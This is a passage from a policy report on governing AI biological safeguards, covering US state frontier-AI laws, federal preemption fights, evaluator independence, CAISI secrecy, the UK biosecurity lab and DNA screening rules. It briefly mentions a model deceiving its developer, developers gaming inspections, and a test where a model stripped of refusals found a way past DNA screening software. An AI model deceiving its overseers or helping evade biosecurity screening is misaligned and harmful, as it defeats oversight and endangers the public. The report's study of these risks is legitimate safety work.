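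In October 2023, President Biden relied on the Act in an executive order that told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, including any red-teaming of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations for most models but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold would have covered specialised tools that the EU's rules mostly miss. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

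Another president could revive the reporting requirement, and officials could then see test results that companies now share voluntarily. Using the Act to make a company repair a public chatbot's filter would be much harder, because the Act gives the government priority for goods and services it needs and doesn't set general safety standards. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

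The federal government can also set conditions when it buys AI. A contract could require a company to have its model's biological safeguards independently tested, report failures promptly and open its records to inspection. Congress would not need to pass a new AI law. But these conditions would bind only companies that sell to the government, and they might cover only the version it buys, not the public version that an attacker is more likely to use.

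The Pentagon has used its buying power to press a developer for fewer restrictions. In early 2026, it labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". The dispute didn't concern biology, but it shows that a government able to demand stronger safeguards through contracts can also demand weaker ones.

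### Suing a developer after an attack

If someone used a chatbot to carry out a biological attack, the victims could sue the developer. In a typical negligence case, they would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries.

They would probably struggle most to prove causation. The company could argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause, or that the same information was on the internet. If the attacker had used three chatbots and a textbook, it would be hard to show which one made the difference. American courts also haven't settled how far product liability law, free speech protections or the legal immunity of online services apply to a chatbot's answers.

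Unlike most of the other federal and private routes, a lawsuit allows a court to order the company to hand over emails, test results and account records. Victims could learn whether staff had ignored a warning about the attacker, or had known for months that a filter was off. The company's own safety framework could also help them, because a developer that had promised a precaution and then skipped it would find it harder to argue that the precaution was unreasonable.

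However, the lawsuit would come after the attack. The threat of being sued may persuade a company to be careful, especially if its insurer asks about biological safeguards, but no developer could pay for the damage of a pandemic. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, a worse disaster would cost it nothing more, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest attacks.

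Congress could also narrow this route. In March, the White House urged Congress to stop states from penalising developers when someone else breaks the law with their product, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026). Depending on its wording, such a law could block many claims over a biological attack, since the attacker would almost always be someone other than the developer.

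### What the three state laws require

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it later amended to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as following the same core template, with similar definitions and thresholds.

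| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Main companies covered | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models used more than 10^26 operations in training | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Biological harm | Expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
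| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Separate limits for first and later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

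California's definition of biological harm covers only foreseeable and material risks, and it excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot that repeated a dangerous published paper wouldn't meet the definition, but one that combined several papers into a workable plan might, because the plan itself wasn't public.

California's computing threshold is 10 times higher than the EU's, and a specialised tool such as Evo 2 falls well below it. Some of the state's duties also apply to companies with less revenue if their models are large enough, but the penalties apply only to large developers. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future, which might require another law.

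### Publishing a plan and keeping to it

*California Enacts SB-53* (Mayer Brown, 2025) lists four main duties for large developers in California. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of risk assessments about their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

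The framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it uses outside evaluators. The company can remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. If it makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

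Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Unlike the FTC, the attorney general doesn't have to show that a false statement influenced customers.

But the state doesn't decide how good the framework must be. A developer could promise very little about its biology filters and comply with the law by keeping that promise. A company that promises to screen every conversation takes a legal risk that a less ambitious competitor avoids, so fining companies for broken commitments may encourage them to write vaguer ones, such as the "as appropriate" clauses that already appear throughout many frameworks.

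The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum is 3%. The attorney general might find several violations in one case, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but a developer wouldn't delay a major product just to avoid a $1 million fine.

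None of the three laws gives officials anything like the European Commission's power to order its own evaluation of a model. New York has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. This office could give the state more expertise than an attorney general's staff would normally have.

### What counts as an incident

The reporting deadlines, including the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois, begin only when something meets the definition of a serious incident. California's definition includes actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It covers theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas the EU's Code of Practice covers the theft itself. California also includes cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, so a company may sometimes have to report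 before anyone has been hurt.

A suspicious customer usually wouldn't meet the definition. In a case like the chikungunya research, for example, the company would know of no harm.

A broken filter might not count as a reportable incident. Suppose a large developer finds in 2028 that it has a gap like Anthropic's in its screening of contractors, but knows of no harm. In California, it probably wouldn't have to file an incident report. It might mention the gap in its next summary for the Office of Emergency Services if it treats contractors' work as internal use. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the company had promised in its framework to screen contractors, or had publicly claimed that it did. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would make no difference, because there would be no incident to report.

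In Illinois, an independent auditor might find the gap before the company did.

### The audits in Illinois

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

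The auditor checks whether the company has followed its safety framework. The law sets rules on what the auditor can access, how long the company must keep the results and what it must publish, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The framework must also address risks from the company's internal use of its models, so an auditor has good reason to ask whether the classifiers cover staff and contractors as well as customers.

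Yearly audits in Illinois will make it harder for a company to break its promises unnoticed than in California, where the attorney general may learn that a developer has ignored its framework only from a whistleblower, a journalist or the developer itself. But an auditor who checks only for compliance can't fail a company for having a weak framework, and with a yearly audit, a filter could be off for months before anyone outside the company noticed.

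The company hires the auditor, and the law doesn't put a state official in charge of the model. If the auditor finds that the biology classifier isn't running where the company promised in its framework, the company can fix the problem, or the attorney general can sue it.

Two other California bills from the same legislative session as SB 53 would have dealt with outside assessors of AI. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models as safe. These organisations would have had to address biological threats, among other risks, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. It covered AI audits of every kind, so it did not define biological harm.

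### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, but Congress can override one by passing a federal law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. By early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court had overturned SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. In March, the White House asked Congress to override state laws, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". A ban on such regulation would cover most of what the three laws do.

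On 1 July, the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override state laws that conflict with it. The agency's example was Colorado's AI Act, which deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The objection is strong for biological safeguards, because the federal government has no binding scheme in that area for a state law to conflict with.

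Lawsuits can still put pressure on a state before a judge rules. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker version while the cases were undecided. California's attorney general might also hesitate to enforce SB 53 in a doubtful case if doing so would invite a federal challenge.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. These are the central duties in all three state laws.

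The November midterm elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes. Under her version, Illinois could probably keep its yearly audits unless the federal law required something at least as strict. Deciding which law was stricter could be difficult if one demanded faster reports and the other more thorough audits.

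Technology companies want a single national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of an industry association, argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. That argument is weaker for these three laws, because they mainly cover companies with revenue above $500 million and use very similar definitions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

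Trump could veto a bill that left stronger state laws in place, and the Democrats won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto on their own. New York's and Illinois' laws are therefore likely to take effect on 1 January, before Congress settles the question.

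## Who holds the testers and auditors to account?

When Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, each large developer will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the developer happy. Outside experts who test biological safeguards today face similar pressure, and few rules protect them from it. Government testers don't need a developer's money, but they answer to politicians who may want to promote AI companies or punish one of them.

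### Who chooses private evaluators, and who pays them

Developers decide which outside evaluators to invite. OpenAI picked the four groups in its embedded programme, and Anthropic gave SecureBio the biology chapter of its risk report. There is no public evidence that a developer has dropped a biology evaluator for being blunt, but a company doesn't have to explain why it stopped inviting one. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

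METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it uses their free model access and computing credits. It still depends on developers for access, since its six embedded staff could do little at Anthropic without the company's hardware and permissions. Donors can also have a financial interest in developers. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and his fortune supports Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety and biosecurity work.

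Developers also largely decide the scope. For example, SecureBio kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could test only the versions that OpenAI supplied. Financial auditors of American public companies also depend on their clients for fees, but they have much stronger protection.

| | Evaluator of an AI developer's safeguards | Auditor of a US public company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
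| Who selects them? | The developer | A committee of the company's independent directors |
| Who pays? | The developer or donors | The company |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer, sometimes after negotiation | The law and auditing standards |
| Who can block publication? | The developer, for evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, but not for METR | Nobody, because the company has to publish the auditor's opinion |
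| What if the company ignores a serious finding? | The evaluator can complain internally and, if its terms allow, publicly | The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, and must sometimes alert the regulator |
| Who inspects their work? | No public body | A public oversight board |

California lawmakers have proposed a register of AI auditors, but a register alone wouldn't make developers act on what auditors find. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require the leading developers to have a licensed auditor but wouldn't force them to carry out the auditor's recommendations either, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

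### What the rules for financial auditors failed to prevent

Many of the American rules followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Enron had hidden debts that audits by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did not expose. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required the lead partners on each audit to rotate every five years, and created the oversight board.

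Rules like these can't make an auditor check carefully. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years and reportedly relied on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly whether the money was there. An auditor who accepts a developer's claim that its biology classifier covers every service, without checking it, would make the same mistake.

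The inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired people from the American oversight board and through them obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Similarly, a developer that knew which biology filter an assessor would check, and when, could make sure that filter was working that day.

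Some of the best evidence on how auditors should be chosen and paid comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed this for some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the economists made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the fee mattered by itself.

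This scheme would be harder to copy for biological safeguards. An inspector can check a factory audit by measuring the smoke again, but testing an AI model's filter takes skill and judgment, and assigning evaluators at random achieves little when only a handful are qualified. Developers could still pay into a common fund that chose and hired the evaluators. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for building the means to check biological safety claims before a new model takes governments by surprise. SecureBio would probably gain from such spending, but it is right about the timing, because nobody can train a team of specialists in the week before a launch.

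### A department that promotes the industry it tests

The American testing centre, now called CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer reported in July that some lawmakers had considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, because Commerce's mission could conflict with safety testing. When it announced the May 2026 agreements, NIST described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. A centre with that role may hesitate to embarrass the companies, especially while they can refuse testing.

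Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, into two agencies. CAISI doesn't regulate anyone, so the danger is that its officials will soften a finding or keep it quiet. UK AISI has some of the same problem because it belongs to the government department that tries to attract AI investment to Britain.

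Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings on subjects such as bioweapons to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The Associated Press described no case of a biology finding being changed, but the public would be unlikely to hear of one.

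### The announcement that disappeared

Details of CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 11 May, six days after the agreements were announced, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the link to the announcement led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

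An explanation emerged in June in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said White House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement while the officials finished the executive order on AI. This is plausible, because President Trump signed the order on 2 June, but no official has confirmed it publicly.

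The deletion hid very little, since a press-release service still carries the full text. The agreements seem to have remained in place, and the centre kept testing models.

### Secret results and secret rules

The centre faced a more serious restriction in June. Hindustan Times reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. The centre could still share results with other agencies, but the public lost a source of evidence independent of the developers.

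Companies' reports only partly fill the gap. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI. Without reports from CAISI itself, outsiders can't tell whether it found fewer vulnerabilities or the companies left out its findings, perhaps because they were classified.

Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the centre publish its research where possible, because other researchers benefit from it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators asked in August how the government decides to restrict access to advanced models, and that they wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex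 if necessary.

The White House hasn't published its August framework on hacking, and officials might handle a framework for biology the same way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only participating companies would learn the details. The companies could therefore help shape rules that the public wasn't allowed to read.

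The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of the letter, one was the seven-page framework itself and 28 were messages to AI companies specifying which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government cited national security and the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists, among other grounds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

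Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think-tank, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the test but "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction would work well for biology, because publishing a rule about who sees the results would not help an attacker in the way that publishing test questions about a dangerous virus could.

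Congress could also receive information that is too sensitive to publish. But the June order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the GAO (Hickok 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

### Testers who used to work for developers

Some government testers used to work for the companies whose models they now test. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, previously led alignment work at OpenAI. Excluding people like him would make the centre worse at finding flaws. But testers who own shares in a developer, or hope to work for one later, have a reason to judge it leniently.

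Collin Burns removed one such conflict when he became the centre's director in April 2026 by giving up his shares in Anthropic, his former employer, Tom's Hardware reported. The White House forced him out after four days because officials were worried about his ties to the company. That concern may have been genuine, but the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and some officials believed the dispute was the real reason, according to Hindustan Times.

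Published rules on owning shares, previous employers and waiting periods would make such a dismissal easier to judge. If Burns had followed them and still lost his job, the administration would have had to give another reason.

### Could officials use early access against a company?

A developer that gives the government an unreleased model also reveals the model's weaknesses and may have to discuss its launch plans. A hostile administration could use that information to delay the model's release or favour a competitor. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies for limiting how the government could use their technology. Protect Democracy has a stake in the dispute because it is suing the government, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports the paper's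 argument.

There is no public evidence that officials have used a CAISI test in this way. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 in the days before export controls took it offline, but Transformer reported that the results had little influence on the decision. The five Democratic senators wrote that OpenAI had also limited access to GPT-5.6 that summer after talks with the administration.

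Companies may hold back information even if officials never misuse it. A developer that expects officials to use any bad result as an excuse to block its product has a reason to share only what its agreement requires. American aviation partly solves this by letting pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, generally agrees not to use those reports to punish them.

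CAISSI could adopt a written rule on which officials may see a test result and what they may use it for. The rule would need an exception for results showing that a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, because the government would have to act on them.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In Britain, the government and AI developers are about to become more dependent on each other. On 24 October 2026, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will do biodefence research, starting with efforts to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Its announced mission does not include testing developers' safeguards or enforcing them.

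The St Kitts Nevis Observer published what appears to be the government's description of the deal. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefence programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also collaborate with the lab.

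If the two companies provide the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the £300 million. Most of their contribution isn't cash, and the credits presumably work only on the companies' own models. A lab that builds its research around those models could find it expensive to switch. The companies also gain a prominent example of their products being used for good in biology.

The government defends the arrangement by arguing that advanced AI can help scientists spot outbreaks and develop treatments faster. It has designed the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, so that the lab can attract people from industry and work as quickly as a private company. The government also hopes that philanthropists will help fund the lab. Supporters could add that even with a larger public budget, the lab would still depend on the developers for permission to use models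 with looser biological safeguards.

This is a reasonable bargain for biodefence, but it could make the government a weaker check on the same companies. The lab's scientists will learn a lot about what experts can do with the models and may find a weakness in a filter, but they may hesitate to criticise a company whose models they use every day. Ministers may also be more reluctant to impose legal duties on companies that support one of their flagship projects.

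The people involved also know one another. Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international work and was previously the prime minister's AI adviser, praised the government's foresight in opening the lab (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). These ties are a good reason to publish the terms, though they don't show that anyone acted improperly.

Those terms could state whether a company can withdraw its credits, whether it sees research before publication, and whether the lab's scientists can report a faulty safeguard to UK AISI without asking the company first. The government gave UK AISI, which is a separate body, an extra £120 million in the same announcement, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. This money should help UK AISI hire more testers, but it can't guarantee them access to the next model.

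### What testers could safely publish

Most of what readers need to judge a test would not help an attacker, so evaluators could publish the facts in the middle column below and keep the hazardous details private.

| | Publish | Keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model and service, and whether the test covered refusals, filters or account monitoring | The exact prompts and the names of sensitive subjects |
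| Access | Whether testers had a model without safeguards, internal documents or live systems | The classifier's settings and the model's weights |
| Time | The dates, the hours of work and the number of specialists | Nothing, in most cases |
| Severity | The number of flaws at each level of a published scale | The method for exploiting each flaw |
| Repairs | How many flaws the company fixed, and how many fixes the testers confirmed | Technical details of any flaw that remains |
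| Independence | Who chose and paid the testers, and whether the company removed anything important | Personal details and genuine trade secrets |

For example, a report might state that three biologists spent 40 hours testing a chatbot's biology filter and found two severe flaws. It might add that the company says it has fixed both, but that the biologists have confirmed only one repair. Customers and legislators would then know that a severe flaw might remain, without the report revealing anything about how to get past the filter.

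Some testers and auditors already publish details of their work. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 described the scope of its testing and the access and time it had. The GAO published the main findings of its covert test but not the prompts. OpenAI's account of UK AISI's work left out how severe the flaws were and how many were fully fixed.

Disclosing a flaw that the company hasn't fixed needs more care, because the announcement could encourage attackers to look for it. Computer security researchers often give a company a deadline, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. Evaluators of biological safeguards could likewise publish a flaw's severity after a deadline, but never publish how to exploit it. They should also rate the severity themselves, since a developer could describe a serious failure as minor.

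When a developer and an evaluator disagree about what to redact as too dangerous to publish, an outside board could decide. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a similar arrangement for a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices, with all the results sent to an independent board of biosafety and national security experts for review. Members of a board that rules on redactions would need to be independent of the developers, and they should have to explain their decisions as far as they safely can.

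Governments could publish the same basic facts about classified tests. CAISI could state, for example, that it had tested a company's biology filter for a month, found one severe flaw and confirmed that the company had fixed it, without naming a virus or revealing intelligence.

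## Would stronger outside powers work?

In the United States, outsiders can test a developer's biological safeguards in depth only if the developer agrees. By contrast, laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens have had to register with the federal government since 2003, let its inspectors in and stop work when officials tell them to. Pathogens are easier to contain than software, but these laboratories' experience is the closest American guide to what compulsory oversight of AI developers might achieve.

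### How the government oversees dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program covers organisations that possess, use or transfer "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin are on the list. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together.

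An organisation must register before it can work with a select agent, listing its facilities, the agents it wants, the people who will handle them and the work they will do. Officials inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which normally lasts three years, and the FBI checks the records of everyone listed. Many later changes also need approval. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments, more than half of which revised a laboratory's description of its work.

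Inspectors may announce a visit or arrive without warning. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when the programme had 230 registered organisations. If they find serious problems, the laboratory can volunteer for a corrective action plan, which officials monitor. If it doesn't, it has 30 days to fix the problems or it risks losing its registration.

Officials can suspend a laboratory immediately if a fault endangers health or safety. According to the programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a suspended laboratory must stop all activities with select agents but may keep them in secure storage. Officials can also revoke a registration, refer a laboratory for a possible fine or alert the FBI to a potential crime.

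The programme rarely uses its heaviest sanctions. In 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one laboratory for investigation over its inventory and records. It told the FBI about 14 security matters. Nine were losses, but eight of those resulted from record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the material in the other. The programme treats the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if inspectors were lenient.

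The programme also reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no known illness among the public, from work in regulated laboratories since 2003. Nobody can say how much of that record is due to the inspections, which have missed serious faults. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had shipped live anthrax spores to other laboratories for more than a decade. Staff thought they had killed the spores. As with Anthropic's unscreened contractors, people wrongly believed a safeguard was working, and regular inspections hadn't exposed the failure at Dugway.

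Federal agencies perform the programme's core functions themselves, with the CDC and the Department of Agriculture inspecting laboratories and the FBI vetting people. A laboratory can't choose a more lenient inspector, whereas a developer in Illinois will choose its own auditor. Government vetting also uses records that a private auditor couldn't search.

### What would carry over to AI

A few companies build the most capable models and keep the weights on servers they control unless they publish them. A government could register those companies, require a list of everyone with access to a model without safeguards, and check that the biology classifier covers every route to the model before it goes into use. Unannounced visits would make it harder for a developer to switch on a filter just for the inspector. A suspended developer could keep the weights in secure storage while it repaired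 the fault, much as a laboratory keeps its pathogens.

Officials can list dangerous pathogens, but they have no comparable list of models. As SecureBio points out, dangerous biological ability is likely to emerge along a spectrum rather than at a clear line. A regulator would have to decide where on that spectrum to start requiring registration, using evidence that scientists dispute.

Only 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents at the end of 2024, while anyone can open an account with a public chatbot. FBI-style checks would suit trusted access schemes better, but they wouldn't reveal what a scientist intended. Of the 18 people the FBI's checks barred in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully and six had serious criminal convictions. Most of the researchers in Anthropic's five cases might have passed such checks.

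The select agent system is also too slow to copy directly. Of the 15 new applications that officials reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two in 2019. Developers release models every few weeks and change their filters between releases, so an AI regulator that had to approve every change would always be behind. It might instead approve a company's procedures in advance, then inspect often.

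Even physical materials turn up outside the regulatory system. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites a federal notice with a count of at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003. Officials can have a forgotten vial destroyed, but they can't do the same with a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### The new rules on ordering DNA

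Governments can also enforce biosecurity when a design is turned into a physical object. Many biologists order custom DNA from specialised companies, and some make it themselves with benchtop machines. Screening means checking that an order contains no dangerous sequences and that the customer is legitimate. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

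For years, American nucleic acid synthesis companies screened orders voluntarily. Under a 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy only from companies that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. NIST will also red-team both the software and the suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's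 *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The government enforces these rules mainly by penalizing buyers. A researcher who breaks them can lose federal funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

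The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would put the duty on suppliers instead. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and require a review of gaps in existing federal powers.

| | November 2026 policy | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act |
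|---|---|---|
| Status | Takes effect in stages until October 2027 | Not passed |
| Who has the main duty? | Anyone receiving federal life sciences funding | Companies that make synthetic genes |
| Who writes the detailed rules? | The White House and NIST | The commerce secretary |
| How could it be undone? | A later administration could revise it | Congress would have to change the law |

A second bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two and cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers. Unless Congress acts before the new session opens in January 2027, sponsors will have to introduce the bills again.

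Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University was more worried about the policy's gaps. It applies only in the United States and doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines, but they don't have to.

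### Is the physical step a better place to enforce?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued for physical controls in *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. He said that software spreads as easily as any other knowledge, and that someone planning an attack won't care whether a model meets a federal standard. But an attacker still needs equipment, materials and a laboratory, which he said governments can regulate without restricting what people read or write. Ball favoured compulsory DNA screening, export controls on synthesis machines and identity checks at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

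AI company leaders Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. They argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The proposal also suits them, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost.

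Yet suppliers also want binding rules. Gammack, the head of a DNA supplier, complained in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips screening can win customers from one that doesn't, because screening costs money and delays orders.

But DNA screening can't replace safeguards on AI. Gronvall noted that scientists can alter organisms without making DNA from scratch. The bird flu researcher Anthropic banned probably belonged to a group that already had samples of the virus, so a DNA supplier might never have seen a suspicious order.

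Screening software also needs constant maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which the software missed some proteins redesigned by AI in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and companies released fixes before the study appeared. But AI will keep producing sequences that look less like anything in a database.

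An unsafe model can also weaken DNA screening. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its learned refusals, the model found a known way past a commercial screening program. Suppose AI safeguards and DNA screening each stop nine in 10 attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 100 gets past both. If every user who defeats the AI safeguards also learns how to defeat the screening, one in 10 does.

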